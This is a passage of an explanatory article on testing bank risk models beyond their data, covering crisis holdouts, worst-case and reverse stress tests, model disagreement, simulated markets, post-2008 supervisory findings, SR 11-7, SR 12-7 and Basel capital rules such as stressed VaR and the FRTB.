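One reply is that a bank can recognise a joint exposure without estimating how often it will cause a loss. Danielsson and Shin name two warning signs: most traders agree about where prices are heading, and they hold similar positions as a result. In the summer of 1998, many commentators expected the dollar to reach 150 yen or more, and many traders were borrowing yen to buy dollar assets. Without using a copula, a risk manager could have asked what those borrowers would have to sell if the dollar fell, and found that it included long-term bonds.

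For some decisions that is enough. Whether severe losses on A and B coincide once in 775 trading days (about three years) or once in 350 (about 17 months) hardly matters to a bank that can survive both on the same day, and either rate is alarming for a bank that can't.

The argument is weaker when the losses are rarer and protection is expensive. If each loss occurs on one day in 1,000, the Gaussian copula implies a joint loss about once in 74 years, and the *t* copula about once in 15 years. A bank might reasonably accept the first risk and pay to avoid the second. Knowing who owns the assets would show that a joint loss is possible, but not which rate is closer to the truth.

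Banks also can't see most of what other firms own. The $100 billion estimate for portfolio insurance was probably too low, because many investors followed similar selling rules informally. Danielsson and Shin want stress tests to model how other traders would respond to a shock, but that requires knowing those traders' positions.

Analysts can also easily find too many joint exposures, because they can think of a reason why almost any two assets might fall together. A bank that held capital against every such scenario could hardly do business, and a systematic search for damaging scenarios would only produce more of them.

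## How can a model be tested where data are missing?

A validator can test a model for a crash that hasn't happened by leaving a past crash out of the data used to build it, running it on hypothetical conditions or in a simulated market, or comparing it with other models.

### Withholding a past crisis

Suppose a bank's records include the 2007 to 2009 crisis. The validator removes July 2007 to June 2009, has the developers refit the model on the remaining data, and runs it through the removed months day by day. The validator counts exceptions and checks how quickly the loss estimate rose. This is a harder test than setting aside every fifth day, because no neighbouring crisis days remain in the data used for refitting. The validator must also remove everything after June 2007 to imitate what a bank could have known in 2007. Otherwise the refitted model can reflect later crashes, such as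 the one in March 2020.

A failure shows that the remaining data did not prepare the model for at least one real crisis. A pass is weaker evidence, because there are few crises to withhold. A model with an even chance of failing in any crisis would pass three in a row one time in eight. The developers also know what happened in 2008, even when the model is built without that data, and probably chose its formula with that in mind. If they adjust a failing model until it passes, they have in effect used the withheld crisis to build it. A validator can guard against this by withholding a second crisis for a final check, perhaps one from another country.

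### Extreme inputs

A model is easiest to stress test when there is a better formula to compare it with. Without one, a tester can still recognise some outputs as impossible. For example, an option to buy a share can't be worth more than the share, and a portfolio can't have a negative variance.

Suppose a tester takes three assets, each with a volatility of 1%, and sets the correlation between every pair to −0.9. In squared percentage points, the variance of a portfolio with one unit of each is:

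3 + 2 × 3 × (−0.9) = −2.4

No three assets can behave like this, because if A and B both tend to move opposite to C, they must tend to move together. A sound model would reject these inputs. A model that returns a loss estimate anyway could mislead the bank in a real stress exercise, where staff may change a few correlations and leave hundreds of others unchanged.

This kind of test can show that a model breaks down at a particular input, but not how likely that input is or that a reasonable-looking output is correct.

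### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

Testers who choose extreme inputs by hand may miss the ones that would cause the largest losses. *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang) describes the difficulty as finding scenarios both extreme enough and plausible enough to be useful. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes a systematic search in which the bank defines a region of plausible market moves and a computer finds the largest loss within it.

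They measure plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance. If *r* is a list of market moves, *μ* their averages and *Σ* the table of their variances and covariances, then:

distance = √[(*r* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*r* − *μ*)]

For a single market factor, this measure is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several factors, it also reflects their correlations, so a pair of individually ordinary moves can be far from the average if they rarely occur together.

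For a linear portfolio, one whose value changes in proportion to the market moves, the search has an exact answer. If the positions are *w* and the average moves are zero, the portfolio's standard deviation is √(*w*ᵀ*Σw*). A scenario at a distance of one unit can cost at most one such standard deviation, so:

worst loss within *k* units = *k* × √(*w*ᵀ*Σw*)

For example, a bank owns $100 million of asset A and has sold short $100 million of asset B as a hedge. Each asset has a daily volatility of 1%. The table gives the worst loss within four units, the moves that cause it, and the shortest distance at which the bank could lose $5 million.

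| Correlation of A and B | Worst loss within 4 units | Moves that cause it | Distance of a $5 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.8 million | A −0.9%, B +0.9% | 11.2 units |
| 0.5 | $4.0 million | A −2.0%, B +2.0% | 5.0 units |
| 0 | $5.7 million | A −2.8%, B +2.8% | 3.5 units |
| −0.5 | $6.9 million | A −3.5%, B +3.5% | 2.9 units |

At a correlation of 0.9, the worst scenario moves each asset by less than one standard deviation. A tester working by hand would more likely try a 4% fall in A. Breuer and colleagues show that the most plausible way to complete such a partial scenario is to give every other factor its expected value, here a 3.6% fall in B. That scenario is also four units out, but it costs the bank only $0.4 million because it assumes the hedge works.

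If a bank sets the size of the region by the share of outcomes it contains, the worst loss rises with the number of factors, even when the added factors have nothing to do with the portfolio. With normal returns, a region that contains 99.9% of outcomes extends 3.7 units with two factors and 5.4 with ten. Adding eight irrelevant factors would therefore raise the worst loss at a correlation of 0.9 from $1.7 million to $2.4 million. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (2020) raises this objection to worst-case search. The objection doesn't apply if the bank fixes *k* rather than the probability, because irrelevant factors leave √(*w*ᵀ*Σw*) unchanged.

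The more serious weakness is that the search takes its correlations as given. If the correlation between A and B is 0.9 in calm markets but drops to zero in a crisis, the true worst loss within four units is more than three times the one the search found. A more thorough search of the same region would not reveal this.

*A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) extends the search to correlations. It models the correlation between two securities using properties they share, such as their industry, and looks for the worst plausible change in the strength of those links. But a bank must still decide how much the links could plausibly change, and it would normally estimate that from the same past data. Recalculating the loss at several correlations, as in the table, is cruder but makes the assumption easy to see.

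### Starting from a ruinous loss

In a reverse stress test, the tester starts with a loss that would ruin the institution and finds the scenarios that would produce at least that loss. The tester then picks the most plausible scenario and asks managers whether it could happen.

If a $5 million loss would ruin the bank with the hedged pair, the most plausible cause is a 2.5% fall in A and a 2.5% rise in B, at every correlation in the table. A mistaken correlation changes only the distance to this scenario, from 3.5 units to 11.2. Managers can therefore discuss what might drive A and B apart by five percentage points without first agreeing on a correlation. A worst-case search at a correlation of 0.9 would miss this scenario because it lies far outside the four-unit region. With less symmetrical portfolios, the correlations also affect the scenario, so the advantage is smaller.

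A single scenario can also give a false sense of the danger. A large fall or a large rise in the market might ruin a bank that has sold options. If the fall is slightly more plausible, a reverse stress test that returns only one scenario will omit the rise. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) therefore starts with the most plausible scenario that would breach a bank's capital threshold, then adds nearby scenarios and others that are almost as plausible. Flood and Korenko, in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, suggest testing a grid of widely spread scenarios instead, as a compromise between ordinary and reverse stress tests that misses fewer risks.

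None of these searches can find a loss that the model leaves out. If AIG had run a reverse stress test through its default model, it would have found severe waves of mortgage defaults but no collateral calls. Staff also need to ask, without using the model, what could ruin the firm.

### Comparing rival models

If several respectable models give very different answers on the same data, most of them must be wrong. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) measured this disagreement. They estimated the one-day 99% VaR of US shares and share indices from the previous 1,000 days, using six common methods: historical simulation, a simple moving average, a moving average that gives more weight to recent days, two versions of GARCH (one with fat tails), and extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest losses. They then divided each day's highest estimate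 by its lowest, so a ratio of one would mean perfect agreement.

| Period, 1974–2012 | S&P 500 | JP Morgan | AIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all days | 1.76 | 1.88 | 2.15 |
| Highest in the 1987 crash | 9.52 | 10.38 | 3.72 |
| Highest in the 1998 crisis | 4.73 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Highest in the 2001 recession | 2.02 | 2.31 | 2.80 |
| Highest in the 2007–2009 recession | 6.74 | 6.90 | 13.89 |

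If the lowest risk estimate for an S&P 500 portfolio was $2 million, the highest would have been about $3.5 million on an average day and $19 million on the worst day around the 1987 crash.

The table exaggerates the contrast because it compares an average with peaks. But Danielsson and colleagues also built 1,000 random portfolios of large financial firms and compared the average ratio in each crisis with that of the preceding year. The ratio was higher in every crisis except the 1990 recession, and significantly higher in 1987, 1998 and 2008. Rises in the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, helped predict later disagreement between the models, but disagreement did not help predict the VIX. The 2014 abstract says that market uncertainty causes the disagreement. The abstract of the published version, *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016), makes only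 the safer claim that the two increase together.

Part of the effect is mechanical, because GARCH responds to a jump in volatility much faster than historical simulation does. A bank that had already rejected the slowest methods would presumably have seen less disagreement, though the data don't show how much.

Agreement between the models in calm periods is weak evidence that they are right. Danielsson and colleagues point out that firms adopted these methods because they worked in ordinary times, and would probably have dropped any whose estimates differed sharply from the rest. All six rely on past prices, so they could all miss the same danger. The ratio is more useful as a warning. A bank can calculate it every day without waiting for losses, and if it rises from 1.8 to 4, managers have good reason to stop relying on any single estimate. They can't use the ratio to decide which estimate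 is best, and a backtest would take too long to identify it.

### Simulated markets where the true risk is known

In real markets nobody knows the true risk, even afterwards. In a simulation, a researcher writes the rules of an artificial market, generates thousands of days of data from them, and compares a model's estimates with the true risk. This shows whether the model works when its assumptions hold and how badly it fails when the researcher breaks one of them, but not whether real markets follow the same rules.

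Cai and colleagues used simulations to test their method of backtesting scenario tables against each day's market move. In their simplest market, oil prices, interest rates and credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) all affect a share index. A bank has sold an option, worth $44.20, to buy the index. Its scenario table covers changes in oil prices and interest rates but holds credit spreads fixed.

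If interest rates rise by 0.3 percentage points and oil prices don't change, the standard table predicts a gain of $3.00. The true average is a loss of $18.04. In this market, credit spreads tend to fall when interest rates rise, which lifts the index and hurts the seller of the option. Setting credit spreads to their expected value changes the forecast to a loss of $15.40. The remaining $2.64 of the loss arises because the index could still end up above or below its expected level, and the seller loses more from an unexpected rise than it gains from an equal fall.

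Cai and colleagues therefore replace the single forecast with a range. Their adaptive method starts with a range meant to contain 90% of results. After a day outside the range, it uses more extreme percentiles from its forecasting model, and after a day inside, slightly less extreme ones. A day outside moves the percentiles nine times as far as a day inside, so they are stable only if about one day in ten falls outside. The other method builds the range from past days, giving more weight to those that resemble the scenario and the current market.

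The main experiment used a market with four factors, fitted to S&P 500 option data from January 2006 to August 2013. One factor was the index and the other three moved option prices. Cai and colleagues generated 6,000 days of data, used the first 2,000 to set up the methods, and tested them on the other 4,000. The bank's risk managers stressed only the first two factors.

The first portfolio held $100 of options that pay if the index falls a long way, and had sold options that pay if it rises a long way. The second belonged to a trader who knew about all four factors and wanted to hide a bet on the third. A computer chose the positions in the index and 12 options to gain as much as possible if that factor rose, while keeping every entry in the standard scenario table within $3 of zero. The table shows how often each method's 90% range contained the actual result, and the range's average width.

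| Method | First portfolio: coverage | Width | Hidden bet: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution known | 90.0% | $27.2 | 90.0% | $15.8 |
| Standard forecast plus range of past errors | 92.1% | $53.4 | 91.7% | $1,113.3 |
| Adaptive method | 89.9% | $28.5 | 89.9% | $19.3 |
| Similar past days | 92.6% | $37.4 | 92.6% | $20.9 |

The adaptive results come from a version that forecasts percentiles with a small neural network. The similar-days method used only the factors that the risk managers monitored. When it also used information on the other two factors, its coverage for the first portfolio was 90.0% and its range narrowed to $28.0.

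All four methods come close to 90%, so coverage alone can't distinguish a useful range from one that is $1,113 wide. The adaptive method would eventually reach 90% even if its forecasting model always gave the same number, because it would alternate between a range that contains almost nothing and one that contains everything.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the hidden bet with a scenario in which the index rises 1.5% and option prices imply higher volatility. The standard table predicts a loss of $3.00, but the true average loss is $20.47. This gap is less alarming than it looks because the scenario would practically never happen. Each move alone is only about one standard deviation, but volatility in this market nearly always falls when the index rises, so the published parameters put the combination about six units from the average.

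The result for an ordinary day is stronger evidence. If neither monitored factor moves, the standard table predicts a gain of $1.80, which is close to the true average of $1.98. But the adaptive method's range runs from a loss of $6.20 to a gain of $10.50. For a comparison portfolio that was roughly neutral to all four factors, the range runs only from a loss of $0.90 to a loss of $0.30. A risk manager who compared the two ranges would know that the trader's portfolio depended on something missing from the table.

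### Why good average coverage can fail in a crash

A method with 90% coverage over 1,000 days misses on 100 of them, and those could include the 20 most extreme days. The adaptive method learns from the days that occur, few of which are extreme.

Cai and colleagues show this in their three-factor market by having the bank assume that one source of volatility is 10% a year when it is actually 18%. With a target of 50%, a typical adaptive range had true coverage of 48% when neither oil prices nor interest rates moved, 25% when oil rose 12% and interest rates fell 0.2 percentage points, and 69% when both did the opposite. The unadjusted ranges were much worse, with coverage of 2% and 19% in those two extreme scenarios.

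One remedy is to keep a separate setting for extreme days, but the mathematical guarantee for each group of days depends on how many it contains. With the step size from the main experiment, the guarantee puts no useful limit on the coverage error until a group has more than 181 days. Ensuring coverage within ten percentage points of the target takes about 1,800 extreme days, which few banks will ever have on record.

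The similar-days method has a related problem, because it needs past days that resemble the scenario. In the scenario where the hidden bet loses $20.47 on average, the method gave a range from a loss of $13.00 to a gain of $4.80. The average loss is more than $7 outside that range, so the range would probably miss most of the actual results too.

All 6,000 days in the main experiment also follow the same rules, with normally distributed shocks. The results therefore support using these ranges to detect hidden exposures in a stable market, but they don't show how the ranges would perform if the market changed.

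### What to do with a bad result

If the validator concludes that the hedged pair's correlation could fall from 0.9 to zero, the bank can limit the model's use, hold more capital, change the model or reject it.

A position limit has to be in force before the correlation drops. Cutting each side of the trade from $100 million to about $32 million would bring the worst loss at zero correlation back to $1.8 million. A rule to cut the position only after the measured correlation drops would cost less, but the cut might come too late if the correlation collapses within days.

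Extra capital works best when the validator can estimate the size of the error. Here the bank could hold $5.7 million against the trade instead of $1.8 million. In *Risk models-at-risk*, Boucher, Danielsson and colleagues (2014) propose correcting imperfect risk forecasts using past outcomes. In a simple version of this idea, a bank whose losses exceeded its 99% VaR on 2% of days would add the smallest fixed amount that would have brought the rate down to 1%. This corrects a persistent error, but the amount would be too small for a crash worse than any in the record.

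When the validator knows what is wrong with a model, for example that it treats a correlation as fixed, the natural response is to change the model. The new version needs its own test, preferably on a crisis that the developers did not use to fix the old one.

Rejecting the model makes sense when nobody can say how large its error might be. But the bank still owns the positions and needs another way to limit them. It could ignore the hedge and hold capital against a four-standard-deviation loss on each side separately. That comes to $8 million, more than four times the model's figure, and the bank might give up the trade rather than hold that much.

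## What lessons did regulators draw from the crisis, and what did they ask of banks?

Well before the crisis, US regulators were asking banks to check their models. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin to all national banks, described three ways to do this: having independent staff review the model's logic, comparing its results with those of other models, and comparing them with what later happened. The OCC wanted banks to check a model's input data and reports as well as its calculations. It had seen several banks suffer serious consequences from wrong estimates or from reading too much into a model's results, and many more avoid large losses only by luck.

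Some of this advice is still sound. The OCC warned that decision-makers often mistake a risk estimate for the worst case. It also warned that staff could hide trading losses or evade risk limits by changing a model's assumptions, since a modest change in assumed interest-rate volatility can make a position look safer or more valuable. Banks that checked the models they bought from vendors often found material errors, though many bankers thought such models had already "met the market test".

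The bulletin contained little guidance on stress. The OCC recommended "what if" estimates, but only with reasonable alternatives to the main assumptions. It also used "back testing" and "out-of-sample testing" to mean the same thing, so a comparison with results from one calm year would have counted as both. In 2006, an OCC official told a workshop that the agency was examining banks' validation processes, but a bank could have met the bulletin's expectations that year without asking how its models would perform in a crash.

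### What supervisors found inside the banks

In November 2007 supervisors from five countries met senior managers at eleven large banks and securities firms, some of which had lost far more than others. The Senior Supervisors Group published the findings in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). When firms recalculated VaR with recent market data, it rose by 30% to 80% at most of them and by more than 200% at the extreme. Firms reported between two and sixteen exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, when a 99% VaR should produce about 0.6 in a quarter. A correct model would have two or more in about 13% of quarters, so chance could explain two exceptions but not sixteen.

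Most firms nevertheless told supervisors that their VaR had performed as expected. Some argued that a measure based on past data could never capture a shock worse than any in that data, and that other tools had to cover such shocks.

Several firms that lost money had based their stress tests on the same data as their VaR. Super senior CDO slices had almost no price history, so staff used the history of AAA corporate bonds instead. Suppose those bonds had never lost more than 3% in a month. A bank that applied this record to $10 billion of CDO slices would get a worst monthly loss of $300 million, no matter how often it ran the test. The Senior Supervisors Group concluded that such tests "provided no new information". The bond history also didn't reflect how a senior slice's price became more sensitive to each further default as mortgage losses used up the protection beneath it.

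Several firms' risk measures also assigned no risk to buying a corporate bond together with insurance against its default. Suppose the bond costs $100 million and pays the firm $200,000 a year more than the insurance costs. If the bond falls by $6 million in a panic while the insurance gains only $4 million, the firm loses $2 million, or ten years of income from the trade. The supervisors did not think this error had directly caused material losses by the end of 2007, but it was the same kind of mistake LTCM had made with its hedges.

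The firms that did better distrusted credit ratings and analysed the underlying loans themselves. When they were unsure what a security was worth, some sold a small part of the holding to find out. They could quickly change the correlations in their models, and some also watched the size of their positions, which requires no assumption about correlation. Some had identified the main dangers by mid-2006, when hedges were still affordable. By the second quarter of 2007, hedges were too expensive. At the less successful firms, risk managers had trouble persuading their superiors to consider severe scenarios, and some said their superiors found larger shocks less plausible.

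This is useful evidence, but the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money, and with a sample of eleven they couldn't separate good practice from luck. Good practice in 2007 probably wasn't enough to get a firm through 2008. According to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), the later stresses affected nearly all major global financial institutions, and most needed some form of assistance.

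The 2009 review blamed funding and management more than models. Many firms had used loans they had to renew every few days, or even overnight, to finance assets that were hard to sell. Supervisors asked twenty firms to rate themselves against the recommendations published in 2008 and found the ratings too positive overall. Several firms admitted taking different risks from those their boards thought they were taking. Staff who brought in revenue clearly had more status and influence than those who controlled risk.

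Poor computer systems were another obstacle. One firm could add up its exposure to a single large trading partner within a day, but at times in autumn 2008 it needed the figures for a dozen or more. Most firms still couldn't easily run regular stress tests across the whole business. They couldn't assemble the positions to put into a model, so a better model would not have helped much.

### Was the mathematics at fault?

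Adair Turner, chairman of the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), was more sceptical about what firms could achieve with models. The FSA's *Turner Review* (2009) has a section headed "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". According to The CFO's *Bank regulation by the numbers*, Turner believed that firms cannot manage many risks with mathematics and that regulation has to constrain them, partly because investors move in herds. In the news report *Turner report published*, the underlying causes he identified are macroeconomic imbalances, financial innovation of little social value, and important deficiencies in the rules on bank capital and liquidity.

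Turner later said in Prospect's *Adair Turner the interview* that regulators had spent ten years revising the international capital rules before the crisis and had "completely failed to address the fundamental issues". Banks had far too little capital and too few liquid assets.

Chris Rogers, a mathematician at Cambridge, replied that the problem was banks' abuse of mathematics rather than their use of it, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. His reply fits a bank that treats a new mortgage security like a corporate bond. It doesn't answer Turner's point about herds, since even an excellent model of a bank's own positions can't show what other firms will sell.

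The Senior Supervisors Group and Turner agreed that banks had trusted their models too much. The Group saw that some firms had coped much better than others in the same market, and emphasised practices the rest could copy, including validation. Turner put more emphasis on capital, because he thought the danger came from firms acting together, however good their models were. Regulators pursued both remedies, and their changes to the capital rules included a "stressed VaR" calculated from crisis data.

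The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*, published in May 2009, was closer to the Senior Supervisors Group's diagnosis. The Committee observed that before the crisis, even the scenarios banks called severe had typically implied losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. It asked banks to test a range of severities and to run reverse stress tests.

### SR 11-7 and "effective challenge"

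In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC issued SR 11-7, which replaced the 2000 bulletin (OCC, 2011). It covered how banks build, use and oversee models as well as how they validate them. A method that produced a quantitative estimate counted as a model even if its inputs were entirely expert judgement. For example, if a committee guessed next year's default rate and a formula used the guess to estimate losses, the bank would have to treat the whole procedure as a model.

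The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to look for error and misuse in each model and to consider the risk across all their models. Several models can share the same assumption or data. At the firms that substituted AAA bond prices for CDO prices, the substitution made both the VaR and the stress test wrong, so agreement between the two did not show that either was right.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Regulators said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. The rating agency analyst who wrote that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and the UBS analysts who warned about subprime had the competence, but evidently not the influence. A validation department staffed with excellent statisticians would also fail if traders could overrule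 it.

The regulators didn't think that criticism from a model's users was enough, because traders have much more reason to complain about a model that overstates their risk than about one that understates it. They therefore wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to senior people. They suggested that a bank could show this influence with cases in which validation had led it to change a model or its use. Such cases are better evidence than an organisation chart, though a bank could cite many changes that were trivial.

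### The three parts of validation

The first part of validation is a review of the model's conceptual soundness. For a mortgage default model, validators would examine the theory, the choice of variables, and whether the loans in the data resemble the bank's own. They would also change several inputs at once, because the combined effect of falling house prices and rising unemployment may be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

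The second part is ongoing monitoring. Staff check that the data and code are still correct and compare the model with alternatives, which the regulators called benchmarking. They also track overrides, cases where someone replaces the model's answer with their own judgement. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

The third part, outcomes analysis, compares forecasts with results, as in backtesting. For VaR, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to go beyond the Basel count of exceptions by looking for clusters of exceptions and checking losses at other percentiles. When a bank adjusts a model, it should run the old and new versions side by side to see whether the new one forecasts better. A model that forecasts losses over several years takes a long time to backtest, so the bank also needs early indicators. OFHEO's mortgage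 model, which the agency never re-estimated while its rule was in force, would have done badly on both monitoring and outcomes analysis.

### What SR 11-7 said about stress outside the data

The table compares the two documents on the points that matter most for testing a model beyond its data.

| Subject | OCC, 2000 | Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions to try | Reasonable alternatives | Extreme values too, to find where the model stops working |
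| Conditions to test | Not specified | A variety, including some "outside the range of ordinary expectations" |
| Comparison with results | Backtesting and out-of-sample testing are the same | Backtest on a period not used to develop the model; holdout samples are no substitute |
| Data problems | Tell senior management | Document the gap, tell users and management, and add other controls |

These instructions are most useful together. Suppose a bank uses a mortgage model that fails when house prices stop rising, as Fitch's did. The developers can find that limit by entering flat and falling prices into the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted banks to monitor whether conditions were approaching such limits. The bank could then watch house prices and buy fewer mortgage securities as growth slowed, even if it had not predicted a crash.

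The regulators also wanted banks to keep validating their models in good times, to catch changes in markets and business practices. They gave the example of a credit model that doesn't reflect changes in how lenders approve loans. A bank using it may make costly decisions before the model's results visibly get worse, which is roughly what happened with subprime default models.

But the regulators did not say how extreme the inputs should be, and they set no pass mark. Their firmest wording, that extreme inputs "should be evaluated", is in the part about development. In the part about validation, they wrote only that banks "benefit from" model stress testing. A validator who reviewed the developers' work properly would still see whether they had tried extreme inputs, but a bank that chose mild ones could claim to have followed the guidance.

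The instructions for missing data leave banks similar discretion. Suppose a bank wants to trade options on an index that is only a year old. Its validators can't run a meaningful backtest, so they record this, tell the traders and senior managers, and perhaps cap the position or require a second model. This is sensible, but the regulators did not say how tight the cap should be. They told banks to reject a model whose flaws were too severe to fix, but a lack of data is not necessarily a flaw in the model, so a bank could go on using a model that nobody had been able to test.

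### Why caution can mislead

The Federal Reserve and OCC were wary of banks that dealt with uncertainty only by making a model more conservative. If the model's distribution is wrong, even an extreme quantile of it may give little protection, as with the 99.9% VaR once volatility had quadrupled.

It can also be hard to tell which way to adjust a correlation to be cautious. Suppose the two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and a modeller raises their correlation from zero to 0.2 to be safe. The senior claim's chance of failing rises from 1% to 2.8%. But the junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and its chance of failing drops from 19% to 17.2%, so the change makes a bank that owns the junior claim look safer.

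The regulators therefore wanted banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, for example with sensitivity analysis. They added that an assumption may stop being conservative over time, and that users may start to ignore a model if they think its results are exaggerated.

### Guidance and how examiners used it

SR 11-7 did not have the force of law, and nearly all of its requests use the word "should". Some large banks also faced explicit, binding validation requirements in the capital rules. In 2000 the OCC had gone further in one respect, calling the use of unvalidated models to manage risk "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". US regulators can take enforcement action against unsafe or unsound practices.

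In practice, banks had strong reasons to follow the guidance, because their managers knew that examiners would be using it. The Federal Reserve addressed its cover letter to the heads of supervision at the regional Reserve Banks and intended the guidance for supervisors as well as banks. The OCC later wrote a handbook for its examiners based on the same principles, and told them to take each bank's circumstances into account. Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how firmly examiners pressed for tests of extreme conditions.

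The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in June 2017, according to the OCC (2026). The FDIC generally excluded banks with less than $1 billion of assets. SR 11-7 remained in force until regulators replaced it in April 2026.

### The 2012 guidance on stress testing

After SR 11-7 addressed the reliability of models, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued *Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations* (SR 12-7) in 2012 to address whether a bank could survive severe conditions. The guidance applied to banks with more than $10 billion of assets, which US law at the time also required to run a stress test every year.

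The agencies told these banks to consider scenarios they had never experienced, including some severe enough to threaten their survival. They also recommended reverse stress tests, partly because these let a bank examine a disaster without judging how likely it is.

Banks often estimate how losses respond to unemployment or house prices in ordinary times, then enter more extreme values into the same model. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC cautioned that the relationship may change under stress. Suppose that in ordinary years each extra percentage point of unemployment adds $100 million to a bank's loan losses. A straight-line model predicts an extra $500 million in losses if unemployment rises by five points. But if the first point adds $100 million and each later point adds $100 million more than the one before, the extra loss is $1.5 billion.

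The agencies also warned that a rapid fall in market prices can endanger a bank even if the losses eventually realised look less threatening, as AIG's swaps had shown in 2008.

The agencies let banks decide how to respond to the results. They wrote that a very severe result need not always lead to immediate action, and that a bank might decide to keep its current course.

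## How do capital rules treat models that cannot be fully tested?

Capital rules give a bank less choice than the 2012 guidance, which allowed it to carry on as before after an alarming stress result, because they use its risk model's output to set how much capital it must hold. They do this whether or not anyone has been able to test the model properly. Since 2009 the Basel Committee has required the models to use crisis data, withdrawn permission for those that fail certain tests, and limited how far any model can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

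### Stressed VaR

The 1996 rules set capital as a multiple of VaR from recent data, so requirements were lowest after a long calm. In July 2009 the Committee added a second charge. A bank had to take its current portfolio and calculate a ten-day 99% VaR using data from a continuous twelve-month period of severe stress. The Committee suggested that a year including the losses of 2007 and 2008 would suit many portfolios. In simplified form:

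capital = *m* × average VaR + *m* × average stressed VaR

Each multiplier *m* was at least 3. If a portfolio's volatility is 1% a day now and was 3% in the stress year, its stressed VaR is three times its VaR, and the bank needs four times as much capital as it did under the VaR charge alone. The stressed VaR charge also stays high through calm years, because the stress year never drops out of the data.

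A backtest can't show whether stressed VaR is accurate. Stressed VaR is deliberately far too high for an ordinary day, so a year without exceptions is no evidence in its favour. The Committee based the backtesting penalty on ordinary VaR alone.

### Expected shortfall from a stress year

Stressed VaR was a stopgap. The Committee published its full replacement, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in 2016 and revised it in 2019. The FRTB sets rules for the positions that banks hold to trade. For banks that use their own models, it replaces both the VaR and stressed VaR charges with a 97.5% expected shortfall (ES) calibrated to a stress year.

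Banks have to search for the worst year in a period going back at least to 2007, and many of today's instruments didn't exist then. A bank may therefore calculate the stressed figure from a reduced set of risk factors with long histories and scale it up:

ES = stressed ES of reduced set × (current ES of full set / current ES of reduced set)

Suppose the reduced set has an ES of $30 million in the stress year and $10 million now, and the full set has an ES of $12 million now. The bank multiplies $30 million by 12/10 to get $36 million. The ratio can't be less than one, and the reduced set must produce at least 75% of the full set's current ES.

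This scaling assumes that the missing factors add the same proportion of risk in a crisis as they do today. A new security whose price moved as little as those of super senior CDO slices did in 2006 would add almost nothing to current ES, so the formula would add almost nothing to the crisis estimate. The Committee barred banks from using internal models for securitisations, which covers CDOs but not other products that may behave the same way in future.

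The bank also uses one stress year for all its positions. If it uses 2008, a desk trading European natural gas is measured on that year, even though 2022 was much worse for gas.

The FRTB limits the credit banks get for diversification between broad classes of risk, such as interest rates and shares. Suppose two classes have an ES of $10 million each and $14 million together. The bank averages the combined figure with the $20 million sum, which gives $17 million. This is a crude way to deal with an unknown copula, but it doesn't require estimating tail dependence. Hedges within a single class still get full credit.

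### Assets that take longer to sell

LTCM's models assumed that it could sell. The FRTB gives each type of risk factor a liquidity horizon, from 10 days for the share prices of large companies to 120 days for some credit products. For a position with a single horizon, the adjustment is:

ES over the horizon = ten-day ES × √(horizon / 10)

Low-rated corporate bonds have a 60-day horizon, so a ten-day expected shortfall of $10 million is multiplied by the square root of six, giving $24.5 million. This scaling is correct if each day's move is independent of the last. If funds keep selling and the bank loses $10 million in each of the six ten-day periods, it loses $60 million in total.

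### Which desks may use a model?

A bank needs permission to use its model for each trading desk. If a desk fails the tests, the bank must use a standardised approach for it, with assumptions set by regulators. The table lists the main limits.

| Test over one year | Limit for keeping the model |
|---|---|
| Exceptions to the desk's 99% VaR | 12 |
| Exceptions to the desk's 97.5% VaR | 30 |
| Attribution test: correlation | At least 0.70 (0.80 to avoid a surcharge) |
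| Attribution test: gap between distributions | At most 0.12 (0.09 to avoid a surcharge) |

The exception limits are generous, at almost five times the number expected from a correct model. A desk whose 99% VaR actually covered only 95% of days would stay within the limit of 12 exceptions slightly more than half the time.

The profit-and-loss attribution test checks whether the risk model values a trading desk's positions in the same way as the systems that produce the desk's official results. Each day the bank calculates the gain or loss on the previous day's positions twice, once with the risk model and once with the official systems. It then ranks the days by each result and computes the correlation between the rankings. It also finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of results. A gap of 0.09 means that, for some amount, the shares of days with results below it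 differ by nine percentage points.

Comparing a risk model's results with the official ones can expose the proxies that some banks used before the crisis. If a model uses a market index to represent one company's bond, news about that company changes the official result but not the model's, so the correlation between them falls.

The test is harder for hedged desks to pass. Suppose a model makes random valuation errors with a standard deviation of $0.4 million a day. For an unhedged desk that owns $100 million of asset A, with a daily volatility of 1%, the correlation in the test is about 0.92. If the desk hedges with asset B at a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of its daily profit and loss falls to about $0.45 million, and the correlation in the test falls to about 0.73. An error nearly as large as the remaining risk is a good reason to doubt the model, even if the result seems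 harsh on a desk that has reduced its risk.

The test also uses only the days that occurred. The earlier shortcut, which ignored the curved part of a position's losses, would easily pass on days when the market moves by one or two per cent, because it would rank those days' results perfectly and barely change their distribution. It would still report only half the true loss for a 20% fall in the market.

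### Risk factors with too few prices

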